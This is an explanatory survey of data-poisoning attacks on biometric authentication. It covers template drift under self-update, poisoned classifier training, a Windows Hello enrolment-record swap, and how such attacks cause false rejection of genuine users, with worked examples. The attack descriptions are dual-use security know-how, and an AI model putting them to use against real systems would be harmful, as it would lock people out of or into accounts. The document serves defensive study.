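# Data poisoning and the false rejection of genuine users in biometric authentication

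## How does a biometric system accept or reject a user, and where can its data be poisoned?

Biometric authentication uses a physical or behavioural trait, such as a face, a fingerprint, a voice or a way of walking, to check that people are who they claim to be. The system compares a fresh sample of the trait with data it collected earlier, and accepts or rejects the claim. Data poisoning means adding or altering samples or labels that the system learns from, so that its later decisions change. Security researchers have mostly studied poisoning as a way for an attacker to log in as somebody else. But corrupted data can also lock out the account's owner, whose own face or voice no longer scores well enough to be accepted. Few experiments have set out to measure this lockout, and much of the evidence on it is a by-product of work on impersonation.

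### From enrolment to decision

When an employee enrols in face login on a work laptop, the camera records some images of her, and software reduces them to features that can be compared. For a fingerprint, these might be minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork; for speech, the energy at different frequencies. Many face and voice systems use a neural network to turn each sample into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that embeddings from the same person lie close together. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, calculate that a colour image of 60 by 60 pixels takes up about 10.8 kilobytes, while an embedding of 512 numbers can fit into 512 bytes. The laptop stores the employee's embeddings, or their average (the centroid), as her template.

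The next morning she opens the laptop, the camera takes a new image, and the software computes a score that is higher the better the image fits the template. If the score reaches the acceptance threshold, the laptop unlocks. Her genuine margin is the score minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.60, a score of 0.72 gives her a margin of 0.12, while a score of 0.55 on a badly lit morning gives a margin of −0.05 and a rejection. She is the genuine user because she is the person who enrolled. Anyone else who claims her identity is an impostor, whether or not they try to resemble her.

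Faces and voices change over the years, so a stored template matches its user less and less well. Some systems correct for this with template self-update, which automatically adds newly accepted samples to the template. A cautious designer sets a separate update threshold above the acceptance threshold, so that a sample that barely passes unlocks the laptop but does not change the template.

No threshold separates genuine users from impostors perfectly. Picture a line of scores from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, with two hills standing on it. Impostors' attempts form the left-hand hill, which peaks at 0.40, and genuine attempts form the right-hand hill, which peaks at 0.80. Their lower slopes overlap in the middle, and the acceptance threshold is a vertical line through the overlap. The part of the genuine hill to the left of that line is the false rejection rate (FRR), the share of genuine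 attempts that the system rejects. The part of the impostor hill to the right of it is the false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of impostor attempts that get through. If both hills are bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.10, a threshold of 0.60 produces an FRR and an FAR of about 2.3% each. Because the two are equal there, 2.3% is also the equal error rate (EER), the single figure by which researchers often compare systems. Raise the threshold to 0.70 and the FAR drops to about 0.1%, but the FRR climbs to about 16%. (These hills are a worked example, not a measurement.)

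An attacker can use poisoned data to shrink the margin between a genuine user's scores and the threshold, either by lowering the victim's scores or by raising the threshold. If the victim's scores all fall by 0.15 and the threshold stays at 0.60, her false rejection rate (FRR) rises from 2.3% to about 31%, although the average over thousands of users would hardly change. Raising the threshold makes false rejection more likely for every user.

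### Three designs

How much other people's data can affect her score depends on the design of the system.

In template comparison, the score measures how close the new embedding is to the user's stored template, and other people's samples don't enter the calculation. To lower a genuine user's score, an attacker therefore has to add data to that user's template or corrupt the network that produces the embeddings.

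Zhao and colleagues describe a different approach, the per-user classifier, which the system trains to separate the user's own samples, labelled positive, from those of a subset of other people, labelled negative. The classifier learns a boundary and accepts any sample on the user's side of it. Their simplest example has a single feature, scaled from 0 to 1. The user's samples all fall below 0.5 and everyone else's fall above it, so the classifier puts the boundary at 0.5 and both error rates are zero. But the boundary's position depends partly on the other people's samples, and if it moved to 0.4, the system would reject any genuine samples between 0.4 and 0.5. Other people's data can therefore cause the system to reject a genuine user even when her own enrolment samples are untouched.

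A shared embedding network can supply the input to either design, the template comparison or the per-user classifier. A developer trains the network once on samples from many people, and operators then use it to enrol people who were not in the training data. If the network learns to place one person's samples far apart from each other, a clean template and an untampered threshold will not prevent the system from rejecting her.

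### Where an attacker can reach the data

Of the places where data can be poisoned, the network's training set is the furthest from the user. Developers often collect faces and voices from public sources, so an attacker may only need to get images or false labels into a collection before training starts, without touching the victim's device. The network may also be trained by a different firm from the one that runs the login. Zhao and colleagues give the example of Clarifai, which hosts models for extracting face embeddings, and note that a developer could pass the embeddings to another provider for the final decision. An operator who buys embeddings this way would find it hard to inspect the data used to train the network. However, it is hard for an attacker to target a victim who does not appear in the training set, and damage to a shared network tends to affect many users.

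A system has a pool of impostor samples only if it trains a separate classifier for each user, and this pool is arguably the most exposed point. According to Zhao and colleagues, such systems usually fill the negative class with data from other enrolled users. Anyone who can open an account on the same service can therefore contribute to the pool by enrolling as themselves with samples of their choosing, without having to pass for the victim. However, they can't control whether the system uses their samples when it trains or retrains the victim's model.

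Zhao and colleagues moved these boundaries as a defence by adding training data. They rebuilt systems for face, voice, gait and touch with four kinds of classifier each, and found that many of the sixteen combinations accepted regions of the feature space where the user's samples never fall. Adding artificial noise to the training data tightened the boundary around the user's samples, with minimal effect on how often the systems accepted the genuine user. An attacker would instead add samples that make the boundary cut into the genuine user's region.

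The data used to set the threshold is harder for an attacker to reach. An operator typically chooses the threshold by running a set of genuine and impostor attempts and measuring the error rates. If an attacker adds "impostor" attempts that score unusually high, an operator who insists on a fixed FAR will raise the threshold, which increases the FRR for everyone. The attacker normally has to be an insider or a supplier of test data, unless the operator recalibrates from attempts logged in live use.

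Poisoning a template through automatic updates takes the least privilege but the most skill. The attacker uses the ordinary login, but must present samples that match the victim closely enough to pass the update threshold. This probably has to be done many times, since each accepted sample shifts the template only a little. The attacker can present a face to a camera or use a program to submit samples directly. Zhao and colleagues list several routes for direct submission: a misconfigured cloud interface, a testing tool for Android phones that replays scripted inputs, or a compromised touchscreen component.

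The remaining target is the enrolment files, which an attacker can poison in two ways. Someone who is present at enrolment, or who has permission to enrol others, can submit bad samples through the camera. Someone with administrator rights over the machine can rewrite the files directly.

### Exposed enrolment records in Windows Hello for Business

In July 2026 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published an analysis by the security firm ERNW of Windows Hello for Business, the Microsoft system that lets staff log in to company networks with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN instead of a password. The 170-page report follows a login from the sign-in screen through the biometric service and its template database to Kerberos, the protocol that grants access to the network, according to ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business full report has been released* (2026). SC Media's *German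 government report details Windows Hello for Business biometric security limitations* (2026) reports that the tests used Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021 and concentrated on face recognition. The template database is encrypted, but everything needed to decrypt it is stored on the same computer. Unless the optional Enhanced Sign-in Security protection is switched on, an attacker with high privileges could change the enrolment records and link a successful match to a different person's identity.

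ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), an earlier post from the same project, describes the procedure. The database has an encrypted header, which holds the key to the templates and a hash (a checksum that reveals tampering) of the rest of the file. Each record in the database ties one encrypted template to one account identifier. The header's encryption depends only on information stored in the system, so an administrator can decrypt it. The researchers enrolled two users, swapped the account identifiers in their records, recalculated the hash and wrote it back. Each user could then open the other's account with their own face.

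ERNW demonstrated impersonation, but the attack also means that the genuine user's face no longer leads to her own account. Her template is intact, her score is unchanged and the genuine margin is still positive, but the name on the record is wrong. A monitor that watched for falling scores would not detect the attack. ERNW add that an attacker could instead replace the stored biometrics with their own, in which case the genuine user's comparison would probably fail.

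Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* mentions moving the biometric data into the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in the computer, as a possible fix. ERNW see no significant benefit in this because the computer must be able to read the templates without any secret from the user, so an attacker in control of the computer could read them too. Enhanced Sign-in Security instead runs the face-matching software and generates the templates in a region of memory isolated from the rest of Windows, as Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* explains. According to Biometric Update, this blocks the attack, but not every PC supports it, and machines without Intel chips may lack the secure camera sensor it requires.

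Rewriting a record in this way takes administrator rights, and an administrator who only wants to lock somebody out could just delete it. Poisoning through normal input requires no such rights, because the samples arrive through the camera, the microphone or an ordinary account, and the system itself stores them with a valid hash. Isolated memory and encryption protect a template from other software on the machine, but they cannot by themselves establish whose face was in front of the camera. The experiments on drifting templates and corrupted classifiers mostly concern poisoning through normal input.

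### Fake traits, lockouts and backdoors

Poisoning also differs from a presentation attack, in which somebody presents a fake trait, such as a mask or a recording, at login. A presentation attack targets a finished system and does not change its data. The same is true of the attack that Zhao and colleagues tested, in which they submitted random numbers in place of a biometric sample. On one system with an average FAR of 3%, random inputs succeeded up to 78% of the time, but the genuine user could have logged in afterwards as before.

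Using a mask to fool the camera at login is a presentation attack, but it also becomes poisoning if the system then adds the image to the template. The same overlap occurs at enrolment. SC Media reports that researchers in the BSI study both enrolled and logged in with a facial mask, and that enrolling people in scarves and glasses led the system to accept another individual by mistake. These findings suggest that poor samples at enrolment make a poor template, but they concern impostors and don't provide a false rejection rate, because a template loose enough to admit a stranger may still admit its owner without trouble.

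The literature classifies data poisoning attacks by their purpose. An availability attack aims to make the system fail for all its legitimate users or for one chosen victim, which raises the FRR for those people. A backdoor attack aims to make the system accept a chosen impostor, or any sample carrying a hidden pattern, while otherwise seeming normal. A competent backdoor attacker will want to keep the victim's FRR unchanged, because a user who keeps getting rejected is likely to complain. However, an attack can have unintended effects. An attacker who shifts a template towards their own face to gain access may also shift it away from the victim's face and lock the victim out.

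## How can poisoned template updates lock a genuine user out?

When a system uses template self-update, samples from someone else can move the template so far from the genuine user's own samples that the system rejects her. *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) calculates how many samples this takes in a face login that stores one average template per person. The attacker in the paper wants to log in with their own face, but most of the calculation also applies to an attacker who only wants to lock the owner out.

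The experiments described here date from 2012 to 2020, and the early ones used face matchers that are long obsolete, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But the geometry behind the results applies to any system that averages samples and measures distances.

### How an update moves the template

In the system that Biggio and colleagues studied, the features of each face image serve as the coordinates of a point, and the template is the centroid c of the n points from enrolment. A new sample x receives the score

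s = 1 / (1 + ‖x − c‖),

where ‖x − c‖ is the straight-line distance between the two points. A sample exactly on the centroid scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

Because the score depends only on distance, the acceptance threshold t and the update threshold θ each correspond to a radius around the centroid. Setting the score s equal to each threshold and solving for the distance d gives an acceptance radius of 1/t − 1 and an update radius of 1/θ − 1. An acceptance threshold of 0.5 means a radius of 1, and an update threshold of 0.556 means a radius of 0.8.

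When a sample qualifies, the system computes the new centroid as

c′ = c + (x − c)/n,

which moves the centroid one n-th of the way towards the sample. An attacker who wants to move it as far as possible picks a direction and presents a sample exactly at distance d. The centroid shifts by d/n, the update radius shifts with it, and the next sample can lie a little further out than the last. Biggio and colleagues took this strategy from earlier work on anomaly detection, and it needs fewer samples than any other. It works because the system compares each new sample with the current centroid and never with the original enrolment images. Many small steps, each of them acceptable, can add up to a distance that the system would have refused in a single step.

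The total drift depends on what the system does with n. Under a finite window, n keeps its initial value, every poisoned update moves the centroid by the same d/n, and k updates move it by kd/n. Under an infinite window the system never discards a sample, so n grows by one before each update and the steps shrink: d/(n+1), then d/(n+2), and so on. After k updates the centroid has moved by

d × [1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+k)],

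which is slightly less than d × ln((n+k)/n). To move the centroid a distance D, the attacker therefore needs at least nD/d updates with a finite window and more than n(e^(D/d) − 1) with an infinite one. The first number grows in proportion to the distance and the second grows exponentially. The finite window follows ageing or a new beard more quickly, and an attacker can exploit the same quickness.

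### A worked example

Suppose samples vary along a single line, the template starts as the average of n = 10 images, and the acceptance radius is 1 and the update radius 0.8, as above. The owner's typical sample lies at the enrolment centroid, so it starts with a score of 1 and a genuine margin of 0.5. An attacker then submits only optimal samples, all pushing the centroid in the same direction.

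| Poisoned updates | Drift, finite window | Owner's score, finite window | Drift, infinite window | Owner's score, infinite window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.714 | 0.31 | 0.763 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.556 | 0.54 | 0.651 |
| 13 | 1.04 | 0.490 | 0.64 | 0.608 |
| 27 | 2.16 | 0.316 | 1.02 | 0.496 |

The system starts rejecting the owner's typical sample when its score first drops below 0.5, which takes 13 poisoned updates with the finite window and 27 with the infinite window. After ten updates in the finite-window attack, the owner has lost almost nine tenths of her margin, but her typical sample still unlocks the system.

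The owner's samples vary around her typical one, so the lockout is gradual. After seven updates, the finite-window system starts rejecting samples that fall 0.5 from the typical one in the direction away from the attacker. It keeps accepting samples that fall 0.5 towards the attacker until the nineteenth update. Between those two updates, her false rejection rate climbs from near zero to near one, and she would probably attribute the first rejections to poor lighting.

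Whether the attacker can log in by the time the owner is locked out depends on how different the two people are. If the attacker's typical sample lies two units from the owner's, twice the acceptance radius, the attacker gains access at about the moment the owner loses it. If the two are closer than that, the system accepts both for a while, and if they are further apart, it accepts neither for a while. Moving the centroid all the way to an attacker two units away would take 25 updates with the finite window and 118 with the infinite one. An attacker who only wants to deny access can stop much sooner and can move the centroid in any direction.

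### A slip in the published formula

The 2012 paper divides D by the update threshold θ in both bounds, but the correct divisor is the update radius d, as in the formulas above. In the worked example, where θ is 0.556, the printed bounds overstate the minimum number of updates needed to move the centroid by one unit. They give 18 with a finite window and 51 with an infinite one, but adding up the steps shows that 13 and 27 are enough.

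The printed version also gets the effect of a stricter threshold backwards. Raising θ from 0.556 to 0.8 shrinks the update radius from 0.8 to 0.25, so an attacker with a finite window needs 40 updates instead of 12.5, before rounding. Dividing by θ, as the printed version does, makes the number of updates fall from 18 to 12.5. The two formulas agree only when θ is about 0.618, where the threshold and the radius are equal.

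The bounds probably came unchanged from the work on anomaly detection, where a threshold can itself be a distance. Biggio and colleagues give the correct radius a few lines earlier, where they explain how to place the attack samples, and they obtained their experimental results by simulating the attack, so the error did not necessarily affect those results. Their comparison of the two windows also remains valid.

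### The face experiment of 2012

Biggio and colleagues photographed 40 people with a commercial webcam, taking 60 images of each person over two sessions about two weeks apart, with different lighting and expressions. The matcher used principal component analysis, which describes a face by how it differs from an average face along a limited number of directions. They used ten images of each person to build the template, ten to set that person's thresholds, and the remaining forty to measure the results. They set each acceptance threshold to let through 1% of impostor attempts, and each update threshold to let through none.

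They then simulated attacks by every person on every other, for a total of 1,560 attacker-victim pairs. In a real attack, the attacker would print the computed fake faces on paper and show them to the camera while claiming to be the victim. The simulated attacker knows everything about the system, including the victim's template and both thresholds. In one pair that the paper examines in detail, twenty fake faces turned the victim's centroid into the attacker's under the finite window. After ten of them, the system already accepted the attacker's real face 40% of the time.

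Over all the pairs, the victims' acceptance rate barely changed after five poisoned updates but fell markedly for most victims after ten. The paper shows this in a chart and describes it, but gives no average. The attackers' acceptance rate rose to between 10% and 20% after five updates, and to nearly 50% against most victims after ten. By then the system was accepting the attackers far more often than the victims, although most of the attacks were still incomplete. The delay is expected from the geometry, because five steps use up only part of the margin and rejections become common only once it is gone. With an infinite window, the attacks needed many more samples to finish and were less effective after any given number of updates.

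These results show that drift can lock people out, but they are a poor guide to how often it would. Even before any attack began, the matcher rejected more than half of the genuine attempts by several of the 40 people. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to variation between images of the same person. The matcher also seems to have separated people poorly. Most finite-window attacks finished in 10 to 20 updates with n = 10, which by the formula puts the attacker's centroid only one to two update radii from the victim's.

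The simulation also assumed that the attacker supplied every update, with none from the genuine user. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge this and add that one could study a mixture of poisoned and genuine updates in a similar way.

Suppose that, in the one-dimensional example with the finite window, the owner logs in with her typical sample after each poisoned update. Each poisoned update pushes the centroid out by 0.08, and each genuine one pulls it back by a tenth of the distance it has moved. The two effects balance just short of 0.8, inside the acceptance radius, so the system never rejects her typical sample, however long the attack lasts. With two poisoned updates for every genuine one, the centroid is 0.83 away after 14 poisoned updates. Her sample still unlocks the system but no longer qualifies as an update, so it can't pull the template back. The seventeenth poisoned update puts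 her typical sample out of range. The attacker therefore has to add poisoned updates faster than the owner adds genuine ones, which is easier if she seldom logs in.

In the 2012 system, the owners would probably have had less influence than this, because for most of them no genuine test image reached the update threshold. Their images varied too much to meet such a strict threshold, but an attacker who knew its exact value could create a sample that just passed.

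### Several templates and a less knowledgeable attacker

A year later, *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to systems that store several templates per person, to other matchers, and to cases where the attacker knows less about the target. It reports that the attack can still succeed, and describes denying the victim access as something an attacker could force, not merely a by-product.

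Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013), in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, give details for one attacker and one victim. In the more realistic version, the attacker has never seen the victim's template but has found a photograph of the victim, perhaps on a social network, that is similar enough to the template to pass the update threshold. The attack then took about 14 fake faces, somewhat more than an attacker with perfect knowledge needed. In both cases, the victim's acceptance rate dropped quickly. Roli and colleagues call this a side-effect because their attacker only wanted to impersonate the victim.

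Their template was the average of the latest five images that had passed the update threshold. This kind of finite window reduces the influence of the owner's images faster than the 2012 rule did. When a system drops its oldest image at each update, n poisoned updates remove every enrolment image. Under the 2012 rule with n = 10, the original centroid still carries about a third of the weight after ten updates. If the system in the worked example dropped its oldest image each time, and all ten enrolment images lay at the owner's usual position, it would reject her typical sample after 9 poisoned updates, not 13.

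*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019), which compares its own attack with the 2013 work, reports that the victim's false rejection rate in the earlier experiment passed 40% after five injected samples and 90% after ten. These figures are second-hand, and the sentence reporting them confuses the false rejection rate with the genuine acceptance rate, so they should carry limited weight. They are plausible, though, because when Biggio and colleagues repeated their 2012 experiment with five enrolled images instead of ten, they got almost the same acceptance rates after half as many updates. Five updates to a five-image template thus correspond to ten updates to a ten-image one, by which point most of the 2012 victims had begun to be falsely rejected more often.

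According to Roli and colleagues, storing several templates per person can reduce the effect on the victim. For example, if a system keeps each sample separately and scores a login by its distance from the nearest one, adding a poisoned sample cannot increase the distance between the owner's face and the nearest stored sample. As long as the system deletes nothing and the threshold stays fixed, it will accept every image of the owner that it would have accepted before the attack, though it may well accept the attacker too. To lock the owner out, poisoning has to dilute her samples in an average or displace them from a store of limited size.

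Lovisotto and colleagues make a similar point about deletion to explain why their attack, a backdoor designed to go unnoticed, hardly changed the victims' false rejection rate. They began with ten enrolled samples instead of five and used an infinite window, so the owner's samples stayed in the template. They argue that this setup is closer to the design of modern face and speaker recognition.

### What carries over to neural networks

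Their system used neural-network embeddings, which separate people far better than the features used in 2012. Better separation makes a takeover take longer, because the centroid has to move further to reach the attacker, but it lengthens a lockout much less. In the worked example, the number of updates needed to exclude the owner depends on n, the window and the ratio between the acceptance radius and the update radius, not on the attacker's position.

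That ratio may have moved in the attacker's favour. Lovisotto and colleagues observe that authentication systems of their time generally used the same threshold for accepting a sample and for learning from it, to keep up with changes in the user. If both radii in the example are 1, the owner's typical sample fails after 11 poisoned updates with a finite window and after 19 with an infinite one.

A good embedding makes the poisoned samples harder to create, because a stranger's face will rarely fall by chance within the update radius of a template that initially contains only the owner's data.

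Some systems also give the owner a way to recover. Lovisotto and colleagues, drawing on Apple's documentation, report that Face ID can update its template after rejecting a face if the correct passcode is entered promptly. An owner whose template had drifted could therefore have it updated with her own face after a rejection, whereas a system that learns only from high-scoring samples would not use the rejected sample.

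### A fingerprint attack that aims at denial

In the face experiments, the lockout accompanied an attempt to break in. *LOPA* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2020) instead aims to lock the genuine user out of a fingerprint system that updates its own templates. Such a system stores a finger's minutiae as a matrix of numbers and scores a login by how many minutiae in the new print match stored ones.

The attacker applies a small linear transformation to the matrix of the victim's stored minutiae. The result is still close enough to the stored template for the system to accept it and update the template with it. The attacker then submits further altered versions, and each one shifts the template a little more. The victim's finger stays the same, so fewer and fewer of its minutiae match the stored record, until the template is useless. The face attack also shifts the template in small steps, but the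 fingerprint attack needs no second person because the altered print doesn't have to resemble anyone else's finger.

Xue and colleagues report that the system eventually rejected the target fingers wrongly, and that average matching scores and the average number of matched minutiae both fell. The genuine acceptance rate, averaged over all target fingers, "dropped by 42.86%".

The 42.86% drop could be in percentage points or relative to the starting rate, and the difference matters when comparing it with other results. If the system accepted 90% of genuine attempts before the attack, a drop of 42.86 percentage points would leave 47.1%, while a relative drop of 42.86% would leave 51.4%. The gap between the two readings widens as the starting rate falls. The figure equals three sevenths to two decimal places, which may reflect a small number of fingers or attempts in the calculation, but that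 fits either reading. Under both readings, the result shows that an attacker who sets out to deny access can cause a large drop in the average acceptance rate, not just in the rate for one or two victims.

The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker must have the victim's minutiae and a way to submit altered ones. An attacker with both could probably log in as the victim, but might lock her out instead to disrupt her work or to push her on to a fallback that is easier to steal, such as a password.

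### Drift without a careful attacker

Templates can also absorb samples from people who are not trying to alter them. Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2013), in *A New Protocol to Evaluate the Resistance of Template Update Systems*, studied this in keystroke dynamics, which recognises people by the rhythm in which they type a fixed password. Typing changes quickly as people get used to a password, so these systems need template updates more than most.

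In the larger of their two datasets, 51 people each typed the same password 400 times over eight sessions. The first session supplied the templates. For the later sessions, Giot and colleagues mixed each person's genuine samples, in their original order, with other people's ordinary attempts at the same password, and varied the impostors' share from 30% to 80%. They always kept all 50 genuine samples per session, so an 80% share meant adding 200 impostor attempts. The 2012 face simulation lacked this mix of genuine and impostor samples, although the impostor samples here don't push the template in any particular direction.

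For each user, the system kept a finite window of samples, which dropped its oldest sample at every update, and an infinite window, which only grew. It averaged the scores from the two. With a permissive update threshold, the equal error rate stayed far below that of a system without updates as long as impostors made up no more than half of the attempts. Above half, the rate rose from session to session as more impostor samples got into the templates. Even at 80%, it stayed below the rate without updates, evidently because the genuine samples added by the updates improved accuracy more than the impostor samples reduced it.

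A directed attack on the same trait did much more damage. Giot and colleagues describe a test by Wang and colleagues of an attack called frog-boiling, in which a program generates keystrokes like the victim's and then alters them step by step towards a chosen target. The attack raised equal error rates from between 9.9% and 18.9% to between 19.1% and 63.6%. A rate above 50% means that the template now fits impostors better than it fits its owner. Giot and colleagues consider the results overestimated, because the systems under attack learned from every sample they accepted.

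Neither study reports the false rejection rate at a fixed threshold, which is what a person at a keyboard would experience. Giot and colleagues set the acceptance threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates were equal. If a template drifted so that everyone's scores fell by the same amount, their measured error rate would not change, but a system with a fixed threshold would start rejecting the genuine user.

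They also tried a stringent update threshold, one that only 1% of impostor samples from the first session would pass. Almost no impostor samples entered the templates, and the impostors' share of the attempts did not affect the equal error rate. But the system also skipped more than 84% of the genuine samples it could have learned from, compared with at most 26% under the permissive threshold, and it ended up only slightly better than a system that never updated.

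## How can poisoned classifier training data lower genuine scores?

Poisoned template updates harm a genuine user by changing the stored record of her face or fingerprint. If a system trains a classifier for each user, poisoned data stored under another person's name can do similar harm by moving the classifier's boundary between her and everyone else.

Researchers have a general theory of these poisoning attacks and have tested a few of them on face and voice systems. None of the experiments aimed solely at false rejection, so harm to the genuine user appears only as a side result, and in one case only as an estimate. The case for attacks on the threshold itself is still theoretical, with no biometric experiment to support it.

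### Two nested problems

An attacker who adds data to a training set can't set the classifier's boundary directly. The attacker chooses the data, the system trains on it, and only the trained classifier shows whether the attack worked. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write this as two nested optimisation problems. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for poisoned data P that will

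maximise L(V, θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises T(D ∪ P, θ).

The inner problem is ordinary training. D is the clean training data, θ stands for the classifier's adjustable parameters, and T measures how badly the classifier fits all its training data, including the poison. In the outer problem, the attacker measures how badly the trained classifier performs on a separate set of clean samples, V. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) also limits the amount of poison to a fraction ε of the clean data.

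The attacker's choice of V determines whom the attack hurts. If V contains samples from everybody, the result is an availability attack on the whole system. To lock out one person, the attacker fills V with her genuine samples only and chooses P to

minimise the average of s(x, θ*) − t over all x in V,

where s is the score and t the acceptance threshold. Each term is the genuine margin of one sample. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes targeted attacks in general as "min-min" problems: the system minimises its training loss, and the attacker minimises the loss measured against the wrong answer they want, which here is "impostor".

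The average margin is only a proxy for the false rejection rate (FRR), since lowering the score of a sample that the system already rejects reduces the average without causing another rejection. But the margin changes with every small adjustment to the poison, so the attacker can use it to decide which way to adjust. The FRR depends on the number of rejections, so it stays the same when the boundary moves without crossing a sample and gives the attacker no such guidance.

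Solving the outer problem takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to retrain the classifier to evaluate each candidate. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), early attacks had to solve the training problem exactly, which restricted them to simple models. Later attacks approximate the effect of training and can handle large neural networks.

An attack on one user is more likely to go unnoticed than an attack on everybody. Cinà and colleagues note that indiscriminate poisoning would fail against a customer who outsources training, because the customer would check the model's accuracy and refuse it. A model that works for all but one of 10,000 users would probably pass that check.

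### A boundary that moves towards the user

The simplest classifier with a movable boundary is the nearest-mean classifier, which averages the samples in each class and puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. Suppose it uses one feature, genuine samples have a mean of 2, impostor samples have a mean of 0, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5. The boundary is then at 1, and the FRR and the false acceptance rate (FAR) are both 2.3%.

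The system trained on 100 impostor samples. An attacker adds 25 samples at 2, the middle of the genuine user's range, and labels them as an impostor's. The impostor average rises to 50/125 = 0.4, and the boundary moves to 1.2. The margin of the user's typical sample falls from 1 to 0.8. Her FRR rises to 5.5%, while the FAR falls to 0.8%.

| True impostor samples | Planted samples | Boundary | FRR | FAR |
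|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 1.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 25 at 2 | 1.20 | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 25 at 6 | 1.60 | 21% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 25 at 2 | 1.02 | 2.6% | 2.0% |

An operator who worries mainly about break-ins would see the second row as an improvement. In a test with nine impostor attempts for every genuine one, even the total error would drop, from 2.3% to 1.3%, although the system rejects its user more than twice as often.

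The third row shows that an attacker can do much more damage with extreme samples. But a sample at 6 is eight standard deviations from the genuine mean and twelve from the impostor mean, so a simple outlier check would catch it. In the last row, the same 25 planted samples have little effect because a pool of 1,000 true impostor samples dilutes them.

The user can't repair this damage by supplying more data of her own. *Implicit Smartphone User Authentication with Sensors and Contextual Machine Learning* (2017) describes a system that scores each sample by its distance from the boundary and, when a user's scores decline, uploads fresh samples from her for retraining. That works when her behaviour has changed. But in the nearest-mean example, more genuine samples around 2 leave the genuine average at 2, so the boundary stays at 1.2 until the poison is removed from the impostor class.

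### Why one sample can be enough

The nearest-mean classifier weights every sample equally, so the attacker needs many poisoned samples. A support vector machine (SVM) instead places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes, and only the samples at the edges of that gap, called support vectors, determine where the boundary lies.

Suppose the lowest genuine sample in the training data is at 1.2 and the highest impostor sample is at 0.7. The SVM puts its boundary halfway between them, at 0.95. Planting one sample labeled as an impostor at 1.1 moves the boundary to 1.15, however many other impostor samples there are. With the bell curves above, the FRR rises from 1.8% to 4.5%. Adding the same sample to 100 other impostor samples would move the nearest-mean boundary by about 0.005.

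Classes in real data usually overlap, so practical SVMs allow some samples to lie inside the gap or on the wrong side, at a penalty. A setting called C caps the weight of any single sample, which also limits the effect of one poisoned sample.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes a way to find a damaging training sample. The attacker copies a sample from the class under attack and flips its label. The attacker then calculates how the SVM's solution would respond to a small change in that sample, moves the sample a short step in the direction that most increases the hinge loss, retrains the SVM, and repeats until the loss stops growing. The hinge loss is zero for samples well within the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily as a sample approaches the boundary and crosses it.

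Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. Adding a single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Most of the damage came from their adjustments to the added image, since a copied image with a flipped label did much less harm before they adjusted it.

An attacker could turn this method into a lockout attack by computing the hinge loss only on the victim's genuine samples. For a genuine sample close to the boundary, raising the hinge loss is the same as lowering the sample's margin. The digit experiment had no genuine user, and the later face experiment counted errors on the user and on strangers together.

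### One crafted face

Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues (2018), in *Fishy Faces*, applied the method to face authentication and report that their most successful attacks caused an authentication error of more than 50% with one crafted image. The master's thesis behind the paper, Garofalo (2018), *Exploring poisoning attacks against a face recognition system*, gives the details. The system used OpenFace, an open-source neural network, to turn each face into an embedding of 128 numbers, and an SVM to make the decision. The dataset contained about 5,000 images of 46 celebrities. The simulated attacker knew the training images and all the settings.

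A preliminary experiment used an SVM trained to distinguish only two people, with 15 images of each. The attacker took one training image, flipped its label and refined its embedding. The best attack caused about ten errors on about 265 other images, where the clean classifier had made almost none.

The effect on confidence was much larger. An authenticator might require a minimum confidence as well as a correct classification, so Garofalo also measured the estimated probability that an image belonged to the right person. One attack point pushed only two images across the boundary, but the share of the attacked person's images with a probability below 85% rose from 8% before the attack to 34% after the label flip and 52% at its highest. At that peak, a system with an acceptance threshold of 85% would have falsely rejected the person about half the time.

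This is the closest the face experiments come to measuring lockout directly, but the test involved only two people and 30 training images. The software also refits the curve that converts distances into probabilities whenever it retrains. The share of the other person's images with confidence below 95% rose too, from 61% to 84%. Some of the apparent lockout may therefore come from a flatter curve rather than a boundary that moved towards the victim.

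The headline error came from a second design, a one-class SVM, which trains only on images filed under the user's name, learns a boundary around them, and classifies everything outside it as a stranger. The planted image was therefore part of the user's class. Garofalo tested each classifier on the user and nine strangers, using five different groups of strangers in turn. In the most vulnerable setting, with 30 training images, the error averaged over all groups rose from about 3% to about 40%. In the worst group, it rose from 3% to between 58% and 61%.

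Almost all of that error consisted of false acceptances of strangers. In the worst group, the FAR rose from 0.3% to 66%. The thesis has no table of false rejections, but they can be estimated from its other figures. Each validation set had about 500 images. Each celebrity had at most 150 images, of which 30 were used for training and the rest were split between two test sets, so at most 60 of the 500 showed the user. An error of 61% means about 306 wrong decisions, and an FAR of 66% on at least 440 images of strangers accounts for at least 292 of them. That leaves at most about 14 false rejections, or 5% of the errors. The clean classifier, which accepted almost no strangers, also made about 14, so the poisoning behind the study's most striking result added few or no false rejections.

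This is probably because a one-class SVM has to stretch its boundary outwards to include a strange image in the user's class. The wider boundary admits people who resemble the planted image but doesn't exclude the user.

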